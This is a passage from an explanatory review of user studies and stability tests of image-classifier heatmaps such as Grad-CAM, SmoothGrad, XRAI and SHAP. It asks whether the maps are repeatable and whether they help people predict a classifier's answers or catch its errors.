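| XRAI, collapsed lung | 0.643 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, collapsed lung | 0.176 | 0.314 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.315 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image, was the most repeatable of the eight methods. But for collapsed lungs, its maps of the same X-ray from two networks were barely more similar than its maps of two different X-rays. With SmoothGrad, retraining the network changed the map more than switching to another X-ray did.

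In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the two networks' heatmaps for the same test pictures.

| Method | SSIM | Overlap of the top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.127 |

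Grad-CAM is very stable by SSIM but only a little more stable than integrated gradients by overlap. Its overlap of 0.110 means that the two maps typically shared about 100 of their 500 most highlighted pixels. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to the concentrated, block-like shape of the maps. Overlap is a strict measure because 500 pixels cover only about half of one Grad-CAM cell, so two maps that peak in neighbouring cells can have almost no overlap and still look much the same. Grad-CAM's SSIM was 0.729 and its overlap was 0.070 for two networks trained with different recipes.

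Re Depaolini and Hasson found close agreement between retrained versions, but only the final layers differed in their study, so the result may not hold for whole networks like these.

Ye and Farnia also tested smoothing, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture. It raised Grad-CAM's overlap from 0.110 to 0.158, though its SSIM fell slightly. For gradient maps, they proved that more noise lowers the limit on how much the map can depend on the training data but raises the limit on how much the smoothed map can differ from the original. They suggest choosing the amount of smoothing to suit the map's purpose. Someone looking for a fault in one classifier needs a map that keeps that classifier's oddities. A scientist who wants to know which signs of a disease are visible in eye scans needs a result that doesn't depend on one training run.

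In *Position*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) studied three networks that were all highly accurate on chest X-rays. They argue that stability depends on both the network and the attribution method. They want researchers either to test stability with several methods or to limit their claims to the method they used.

Results that combine many maps seem steadier than individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares how networks rank the regions of a picture to find shortcuts. Individual maps can vary with the training seed, but the main correlations between the rankings stayed very similar across seeds for both ResNet-50 and InceptionV3.

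### Why a stable map can still be wrong

XRAI's maps were the most repeatable in the study by Arun and colleagues, but they also stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. For collapsed lungs, the SSIM between maps from the trained and fully randomised networks was 0.814, compared with 0.643 between maps from two trained networks, so much of the map must have come from the X-ray itself.

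*FedXCrop* (2026) reports something similar for SmoothGrad, using 40 photographs of apple leaves. After the final classifying layer and the last block of feature maps were given random weights, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, while Grad-CAM's had a correlation of 0.37. Grad-CAM's maps were less stable here because they responded more to what the network had learned.

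An edge detector is the extreme case, because its output doesn't depend on the classifier. It produces the same map for an image every time, even after the classifier is retrained. If one husky classifier uses the snow and its replacement uses the ears, a faithful heatmap would have to change, but the edge detector draws the same outlines for both.

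## Do heatmaps help people predict what a classifier will do?

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers. Someone who knows that it tells wolves from huskies by whether there is snow in the picture will expect it to call a husky on snow a wolf. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well people can predict a classifier's answers, and they can test heatmaps by measuring whether people predict better when they see the maps.

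Most studies have a training phase and a test phase. *VisionLogic* (2025), which introduces a method for finding the visual concepts behind a classifier's decisions, uses a common arrangement. During training, people see pictures with the classifier's predictions and explanations, and during the test they see only new pictures and predict the classifier's answers. A control group does the same without ever seeing an explanation.

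The control group matters because people can often predict a classifier's answers without understanding how it works. If a classifier labels 90 per cent of animal photographs correctly, anyone who recognises the animals and assumes that the classifier does too will correctly predict 90 per cent of its answers. Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing pictures so that the classifier mislabels half of them.

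A good study also includes a group that sees maps unrelated to the classifier, because any coloured overlay may make people look at a picture more carefully. If these maps help as much as Grad-CAM does, the benefit didn't come from the explanation.

The test pictures should come without maps, because a map can reveal the classifier's answer. Suppose a program paints a red disc on every picture that the classifier labels "husky" and a blue disc on every picture it labels "wolf". People would soon predict every answer correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Grad-CAM can also reveal the answer, though less obviously. Software usually draws its map for the predicted class, so if a photograph contains a cat and a dog and the map highlights the dog, the classifier probably answered "dog".

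### The 2016 Grad-CAM studies

In one of two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object and made a heatmap for each kind. They asked 43 workers which kind a heatmap depicted. The workers answered correctly 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation.

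The study had no group without a map, but such a group could only have guessed and would have been right about half the time. Guided Grad-CAM therefore beat guessing by about 11 percentage points, less than its 17-point lead over Guided Backpropagation. The workers also read the class off the map, which simulatability studies are designed to prevent, and didn't have to predict anything about a new picture.

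Reading the class off a map may be harder with newer classifiers that match pictures with text, such as CLIP. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, found that a map for "cat" often highlights a dog when there is no cat in the picture. These classifiers turn each class name into a list of numbers, and related names get similar lists. If the heatmap method is linear in those numbers, the map for an absent class B in a picture of class A is

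V_B = cos θ · V_A + R

where V_A is the map for A, θ is the angle between the two lists, and R is the part of the map that is specific to B. Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, cos θ averaged 0.59. The "cat" map therefore contains a fainter copy of the "dog" map, and if R is small, rescaling the colours makes the copy about as bright as the original.

The other study from 2016 was about trust. Selvaraju and colleagues chose pictures that both VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, had labelled correctly. Fifty-four workers saw a visualisation from each network and rated which seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

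This study had no group without a map either. People who saw only two identical predictions would have had no reason to prefer one network, so their average rating should have been close to zero. The ratings of 1.27 and 1.00 are therefore good evidence that people saw a difference between the visualisations. But with only one pair of networks, it is unclear whether they were recognising reliability or just preferred neater heatmaps, which a worse network might also produce.

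Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, so the results don't carry over directly to the plain, blurrier Grad-CAM maps that most people now use.

### Learning from examples

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would find a cat or a horse in 14 pictures. For each picture, participants saw 12 similar examples from the training set and the network's answers for them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples, but not of the picture they had to predict. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than Grad-CAM.

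Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing participants the network's scores for the examples had no significant effect.

The small overall gain seems to have come mostly from pictures in which the network missed the animal. The paper reports accuracy for each type of picture, and its figures imply roughly this breakdown, if the two groups were equally large and the figures in its conclusion are for people who saw heatmaps:

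| Pictures | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Network correctly found the animal (6) | 80% | 79% |
| Network found an animal that wasn't there (4) | 49% | 45% |
| Network missed the animal (4) | 44% | 30% |
| All 14 | 60.7% | 55.1% |

Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about the separate types. They didn't fully balance the order of the tasks and included no pictures in which the network correctly found no animal.

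Leaving out those pictures also made it effective to predict "yes" every time. The network gave that answer for ten of the 14 pictures, so this strategy would have scored 71 per cent, well above the 60.7 per cent scored by the group with heatmaps. Participants didn't know this, but it makes the group's score weak evidence of understanding, even though it is above 50 per cent.

The heatmaps had a clearer effect on which features participants thought the network was sensitive to. Parts that a heatmap can mark, such as legs, ears or an outline, made up 84 per cent of the features listed by people with heatmaps and 55 per cent of those listed by people without. People without heatmaps more often mentioned the background, the colours or the quality of the picture. If the network did respond to contrast or lighting, the heatmaps may have drawn people's attention away from these.

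### Three tasks, with controls

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with all the controls described above. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723, excluding those who failed a practice task on using heatmaps, a quiz about the instructions or an attention check. The results therefore apply to fairly careful people who already knew how to read a heatmap.

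Each participant did one of three tasks:

- Predict whether a classifier would answer "husky" or "wolf". It had learned to rely on the background, as in the LIME example.
- Predict which of two plant families a classifier would assign to a leaf. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- Predict whether a ResNet-50 would answer "red fox" or "kit fox", two ImageNet classes that it often confuses.

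In each of three rounds, participants studied five new pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven others. They could look back at the five examples during the test, but the seven test pictures had no heatmaps. For the animals, the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so naming the animal correctly didn't help participants predict its answer.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six of the groups each trained with a different kind of heatmap, one saw no heatmap, and one saw an uninformative map that marked whatever stood out to the eye, without using the classifier. The researchers measured the utility of a heatmap as

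utility = accuracy of people trained with the heatmap / accuracy of people trained without one

and averaged it over the three rounds. A utility of 1 means that the heatmap made no difference. An asterisk marks heatmaps that were significantly better than none:

| Heatmap shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
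| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies and wolves. Over the three rounds, people who had trained with it predicted an average of 82 per cent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62 per cent for people without heatmaps and 59 per cent for people with the uninformative map. This is the strongest evidence that Grad-CAM can teach people how a classifier behaves. The benefit came from the content of the maps, and people could apply what they had learned to new pictures.

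For the leaves, Grad-CAM's advantage was not statistically significant. People without heatmaps correctly predicted 75 per cent of the classifier's answers, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.33. Grad-CAM closed about 30 per cent of the gap between the group without heatmaps and a perfect score, compared with 54 per cent for huskies and wolves. It helped less with the leaves, but comparing utilities makes the difference look larger than it is.

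In the fox task, no heatmap improved people's predictions. Grad-CAM had the lowest utility, 0.90, but the differences between the groups were not significant, so this isn't good evidence that it did harm. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their evidence is thin, since the uninformative map lowered accuracy only slightly in two tasks and raised it slightly in the third.

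### Where but not what

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of the image the classifier used but not which features of those parts mattered. If the heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, people can't tell from it whether the classifier responds to pointed ears, broad ears or the colour of the fur on them. For huskies and wolves, the location was enough, because once people saw that the classifier used the background, they could easily see that some backgrounds were snow and others grass.

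To test this idea, the researchers used a computer measure of visual similarity to compare the regions that the heatmaps highlighted in each task's two classes. The heatmaps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and the highlighted regions of the two foxes were very similar.

The explanation is plausible, but three tasks can't establish it, because the fox task differed from the others in other ways too. The researchers deliberately chose a pair that ResNet-50 confuses, and its mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by training a classifier to use a known difference between the foxes' ears and telling some participants what the difference was.

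A heatmap's usefulness may also depend on the size of the image features the classifier relies on. Plain gradients were among the least useful heatmaps for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because the leaf classifier relied on fine details such as veins and edges, which Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurs together. Plain gradients can mark such details but break up a large patch of snow into scattered dots. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

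People sometimes can't recognise what a heatmap has marked. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the parts of a picture that Grad-CAM had selected and asked what kind of picture it was. People found this easy for landscapes and indoor scenes but hard for objects. The pattern was reversed when XRAI selected the parts. The participants were naming pictures, not predicting a classifier's output, but people seem unlikely to learn a classifier's rule from regions they can't identify.

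### Predicting what happens when parts are hidden

People can also be asked to predict how a classifier would react if part of a picture were missing. Shitole, Li and colleagues tested this with 60 students in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020). For each of ten pictures, the students saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought a VGG network would score higher for the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then again with a Grad-CAM map, a map from another method called I-GOS, or a structured attention graph, the researchers' own method.

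Students with Grad-CAM got 5.3 out of 10 right on average, and those with I-GOS got 5.4. Guessing would give 5. The students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

One reason is that a network can often recognise a picture from any of several parts. The researchers divided ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence when everything else was hidden. In about 80 per cent of pictures, ten patches or fewer were enough. Some pictures had several such groups that didn't overlap, and a single heatmap can't show that any one of them would be enough. Shapley values have the same problem, as in the example of the cat's two ears.

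A structured attention graph shows up to three of these groups and how the network's confidence changes as patches disappear from each. Students who used the graphs got 8.6 out of ten right. The comparison favours the graphs somewhat. They contain the network's actual scores for some partly hidden pictures, so it makes sense that they help people predict the effects of hiding patches. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph, but those using a version without this feature still did significantly better than those using Grad-CAM. The graphs took longer to read than the heatmaps.

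### Do better scores mean better predictions?

Researchers usually use automatic tests such as deletion to choose between heatmap methods. If these tests are a good guide to a heatmap's usefulness, methods with better scores should help people predict more accurately what a classifier will do.

Across six methods and three tasks, Colin and colleagues found only a weak link between deletion scores and utility, and if anything it was negative. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves had among the best deletion scores. Poor faithfulness scores also could not explain why the heatmaps failed to help with the foxes. Visually simpler heatmaps tended to be more useful for the huskies and wolves, but this was not clear for the leaves.

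*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME using answers from 166 graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three pictures with heatmaps and estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified pictures of that class correctly. They also predicted which of six further pictures the model would classify correctly.

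| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but only by two or three points. On single pictures, they did significantly better than only the LIME group. All three groups reported similar trust in the classifier and the heatmaps, and similar satisfaction with the explanations, so these ratings did not reflect Grad-CAM's advantage.

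That advantage may come partly from how the researchers displayed the heatmaps. They laid the Grad-CAM colours over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. All participants could see the original photograph above the heatmap, which probably reduced the effect of this difference.

The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped. ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet pictures correctly. If the pictures in the study were typical, someone who always predicted "correct" would have been wrong about 25 per cent of the time, less often than any of the three groups.

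Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, including deletion, but it was not the most useful method. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most. That advice looks risky because the method partly reconstructs the input picture.

The researchers also checked whether participants judged a class more accurately when its heatmaps had better scores. They tested seven measures for each of the three methods, and 12 of the 21 links were significant. Better scores went with higher accuracy in five of these and with lower accuracy in seven. For Grad-CAM, deletion scores were not significantly linked to accuracy, but participants were more accurate when more of the heatmap lay on the object. With only 12 classes, a few unusual ones could have produced some of these links.

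Faithfulness may still matter to people even if a heatmap's faithfulness score is only weakly linked to how well they predict the classifier's output. Deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and the methods differ in how coarse, noisy or familiar their heatmaps look. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making artificial heatmaps whose correctness they could set exactly.

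The researchers used line charts instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about animals or objects. Each line rose and fell at random, and at one place the researchers added a peak for class A or a dip for class B. The random peaks and dips were about as large as the added ones, so people needed the heatmap to find the right place. Participants were told that an AI had assigned the classes, but there was no real classifier, and the classes always followed the peak-or-dip rule.

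200 people made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but it couldn't give the answer away, because the location of the peak or dip had nothing to do with the class. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it only partly covered the right place:

| Share of the right place covered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
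| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Correctness clearly mattered, since people with 70 or 55 per cent coverage did significantly worse than people with fully correct heatmaps and barely better than chance. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent coverage was not statistically significant, but the study couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. Real heatmap methods may well differ by no more than those 15 points, which could be one reason comparisons between them find so little difference.

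Even fully correct heatmaps didn't work for everyone. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly, while many of the others stayed close to chance. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that the rule depended on the difference between a peak and a dip. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly afterwards. Colin and colleagues had proposed the same kind of problem for the foxes, that people could see where to look but not what mattered there, though line charts are very different from photographs.

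People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55 per cent coverage, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed. Some recent studies of heatmaps still rely on such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a classifier's decision and whether they trusted its answer, but the rating task did not involve predicting what the classifier would do next.

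## Do heatmaps help people catch wrong predictions?

Outside experiments, people usually see a classifier's answer and have to decide whether to believe it. A birdwatcher's identification app, for example, might show a species name with a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights a branch instead of the bird, the birdwatcher may catch a mistake. But if it covers the bird, they may accept a wrong name they would otherwise have rejected, which researchers call over-reliance.

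### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A person who judges predictions can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a right prediction or accepting a wrong one. Let p be the share of predictions that are right, A the share of right predictions that the person accepts, and R the share of wrong predictions that the person rejects. Then

accuracy = p·A + (1 − p)·R

Suppose a heatmap raises A from 87.5 to 97.5 per cent but lowers R from 60 to 30 per cent.

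| Share of predictions that are right | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 84% |
| 50% | 74% | 64% |

In both rows, the person catches half as many errors with the heatmap as without it. A study that used the first mix and reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the heatmap helped.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why it is useful to report people's accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong, although it did not test heatmaps. Seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on items the model had got right. On items it had got wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

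### Heatmaps and similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 classifier had labelled pictures correctly. About half of them judged ImageNet pictures and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing more, and each of the others also saw one of these:

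- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of a picture that best preserves the class score
- a map from a program that marks the most prominent object and has no connection with the classifier
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the picture in question

The researchers had dropped SHAP after a pilot. They chose the test pictures so that the classifier was right about a third of them. Another third were ordinary pictures it had mislabelled, and the rest were adversarial pictures, which the researchers had altered almost imperceptibly to make it fail. In this table, the overall accuracy covers all three kinds, while the other columns leave out the adversarial pictures:

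| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: overall accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Dogs: overall accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.71% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.56% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.67% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
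| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.67% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.08% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.20% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to overall accuracy. On ImageNet, people shown similar pictures did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. On the dog pictures, people shown similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the classifier's confidence. Rejecting every label on the dog pictures would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, which is better than any of the five groups did.

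The dog results also suggest that some of the maps changed how willing people were to accept a label without making them better at judging it. The percentage of right labels accepted plus the percentage of wrong labels rejected was about 117 for confidence alone, for Grad-CAM and for the map that ignored the classifier. Accepting labels at random would give 100.

### Why heatmaps did better on a realistic mix

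The test contained far more errors than a user would normally see, since ResNet-34 labels about 73 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how accurate people would be on a realistic mix without adversarial pictures. They sorted the pictures into six groups by whether the label was right and how confident the classifier was. They then weighted people's accuracy in each group by how common that group is in the full dataset.

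On this estimate, people were more accurate with heatmaps on ImageNet. A rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 55 per cent would be right 80.79 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.79 per cent of the time, and people with Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmaps, were right 88.77 per cent of the time.

Nearly all of that four-point gain comes from pictures that the classifier labelled correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. These made up only a ninth of the test, but 71 per cent of the realistic mix of dog pictures and probably a similar share for ImageNet. People with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0 per cent of these labels, compared with 92.2 per cent for people without a map. With about 100 answers in each group, that is roughly two mistakes instead of eight, so the gain depends on very few answers.

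Catching errors also accounts for little of the gain. When the classifier was wrong but at least 80 per cent confident, which is when users most need a warning, people with Grad-CAM rejected 40 per cent of the labels, compared with 43 per cent for people without a map.

The realistic mix changed the ranking for dogs even more. People shown similar pictures had the second-lowest accuracy in the original test, but on the realistic mix they came first with 82.88 per cent. They accepted more labels than any other group, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. They were also the only group to beat the best confidence rule, which scored 81.14 per cent.

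### A map that ignored the classifier

The map that marked the most prominent object did about as well as Grad-CAM in the original test. On the realistic ImageNet mix, all three kinds of heatmap, including this one, beat the confidence rule by about six to eight points. The study therefore gives little reason to think people benefited from what Grad-CAM showed about the classifier.

Grad-CAM's maps may still have been faithful. The classifier probably does use the main object in a typical ImageNet picture, so a faithful map would mark much the same area as an object detector. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong, which may also be why the heatmaps didn't help with the two kinds of fox.

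People learn more from a heatmap when the classifier relies on something they don't expect, such as the background in the husky and wolf task, where Grad-CAM did help.

### When similar pictures mislead

Similar training pictures can show people what the predicted class looks like, which a heatmap does not. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The training pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. But the classifier often confuses dog breeds that look nearly identical, and similar pictures then make the wrong breed more convincing.

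A larger follow-up with about 60 people per method, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), found the same problem with pictures of birds. It tested classifiers that label a picture by comparing it with training pictures. People who saw the most similar training pictures rejected 33 per cent of the wrong labels, while people who saw no explanation rejected 41 per cent. People who saw a version that also drew boxes around five pairs of matching patches, such as two wings, rejected 53 per cent.

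The groups judged different classifiers, which made different mistakes, so these percentages are not strictly comparable. A fairer comparison kept the classifier and training pictures the same and showed or hid the boxes. Overall accuracy was 69.7 per cent with the boxes and 65.7 per cent without them, a significant difference. The boxes may help because they let people check the match part by part. But on ImageNet the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who did best were shown no explanation.

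### Choosing between four predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret, and hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the right predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. For ImageNet pictures, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. The three other kinds of explanation also led people to believe more than half of the wrong predictions.

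Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, a tendency to look for reasons why a prediction is right. Participants could barely tell right from wrong bird predictions, but the results don't show that the heatmaps made them believe the predictions, because people may tend to believe a computer anyway. The researchers left out a group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had nothing to judge. A group shown random maps would have been a useful control.

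The main task showed four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its own map, and asked people to pick the right one. The researchers also asked which of the four the classifier itself had chosen. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and these are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Question | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: which prediction is right? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
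| Birds: which did the classifier choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: which prediction is right? | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: which did the classifier choose? | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The 71.2 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the classifier is right, both questions have the same answer. Someone who always recognised the classifier's choice from its map, and always trusted that choice, would score 100 per cent in the first column and zero in the second. The bird results suggest that people were doing something like this. When the classifier was wrong, they could still identify its choice about half of the time, but they did no better than guessing at the right answer.

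People still wanted the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Known errors and faulty maps

A heatmap might also help explain an error that someone has already noticed. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a picture and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given from five options. Some workers also saw five visual explanations together, produced by Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Extremal Perturbation.

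The explanations made people worse at the task. Accuracy fell from 81 to 73 per cent in one experiment and from 73 to 63 per cent in a stricter one, which gave the same 200 pictures to two separate sets of workers. In the stricter experiment, accuracy fell most for errors between things that look alike (from 84 to 66 per cent) and errors caused by the background (from 59 to 41 per cent). People did slightly, but not significantly, better with the explanations when the classifier had used only part of an object or had named a different object in the picture.

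The four false options were random ImageNet labels, so the label that most resembled the object was often a good guess. The five maps may have distracted workers from that label. Because workers saw all five at once, the study can't show whether Grad-CAM alone would have done harm.

A heatmap should also warn people when a model relies on the wrong things. Chu, Roy and Andreas tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) by asking 1,058 people to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. The participants' average error was 10.0 years when they guessed alone, 8.4 when they saw a model's guess, and 8.0 when they also saw its integrated gradients map.

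Other groups saw the same good guesses with faulty maps. The average error was 8.5 years with maps from a model that had learned to use the background, and 8.7 years with random maps that avoided the face. None of the maps significantly changed people's accuracy or how closely they followed the model. On a seven-point scale, people rated the real maps 5.37 for clarity and reasonableness and the random ones 4.71, even though the random maps marked areas such as the wall. People who were introduced to the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot, also had an average error of 8.0 years.

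The faulty maps did no measurable harm, but they also didn't make people rely on the model less, even when its guess was poor. Some participants noticed that a map made no sense and followed the guess anyway because the age seemed about right.

### Does it matter whether the map covers the object?

Localisation scores such as the pointing game have mostly been a poor guide to how well people judge predictions. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with people's accuracy on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.22, so the scores explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both image sets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

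Kim and colleagues found correlations near zero between localisation scores and people's confidence in a prediction, and no meaningful link between the scores and people's choices among four predictions. The study by Kares and colleagues described earlier did find a link between localisation and people's accuracy with Grad-CAM. Neither Shen and Huang nor Chu and colleagues reported a comparison with localisation scores.

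Where a heatmap falls may be of little help in detecting errors, even for a computer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each. They measured how concentrated the attributions were in a relevant part of the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence.

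The detector's score was the area under the curve, which is the probability that it rates a random wrong decision as more suspect than a random right one. Adding the heatmap measure never raised this score by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the link between the measure and correctness reversed from one hospital to another, so a rule learned at the first made the detector worse at the second. A person might notice something in a heatmap that this measure doesn't capture, but highlighting in the right place doesn't seem to be a reliable sign that a prediction is right.

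### Lay workers, short training and small samples

Most of these studies used lay people, who may not know how to use a heatmap. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that at least 62 per cent relied on lay participants. Most participants in the bird studies could not check, as an ornithologist could, whether a marked wing bar separates two species. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that testing experts on a real task would be better.

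The evidence from experts is limited but no more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68 per cent of the time, and the six who used similar pictures instead were right 77 per cent of the time. No expert worked without an explanation, and the groups were too small for firm conclusions. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study of professional fraud analysts in which neither SHAP nor LIME improved decisions compared with showing the model's prediction alone. The analysts were judging online purchases, however, not pictures.

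Training was also brief. Nguyen and colleagues gave people five practice questions with feedback, and Chu and colleagues gave them a short guide. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that extensive training might have changed their results, but they point to earlier research on a different task, in which training didn't improve performance once people could also see the model's predictions. Understanding the format of an explanation may not be enough to judge predictions either. In one of the *HIVE* studies, people answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly but did no better than chance at judging the predictions of a tree-based classifier.

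The objection about sample size is stronger. With about 30 people per group, the ImageNet comparison between Grad-CAM and confidence alone has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The age study was larger and had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year, but it could also have missed smaller effects.

Results were mixed across the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared heatmaps with no explanation. For at least one condition or measure, 55 per cent of the studies reported a benefit, 30 per cent a harm and 70 per cent no effect. Heatmaps mostly helped with the AI's wrong predictions when people had to work out what the AI was doing, but they helped only when the AI was right if people had to judge the picture itself.

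## Has SHAP been tested with people looking at images?

Most of the experiments described so far did not include SHAP. At least five studies since 2022 have shown people SHAP maps of images, but only two asked people to work out something about a classifier. The other three asked people which maps they preferred, and one of those also asked them to name the object in the picture. Four of the five studies appear in papers that introduce a new explanation method, so the standard versions of SHAP mostly served as baselines for comparison.

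### Sharing out credit in stories

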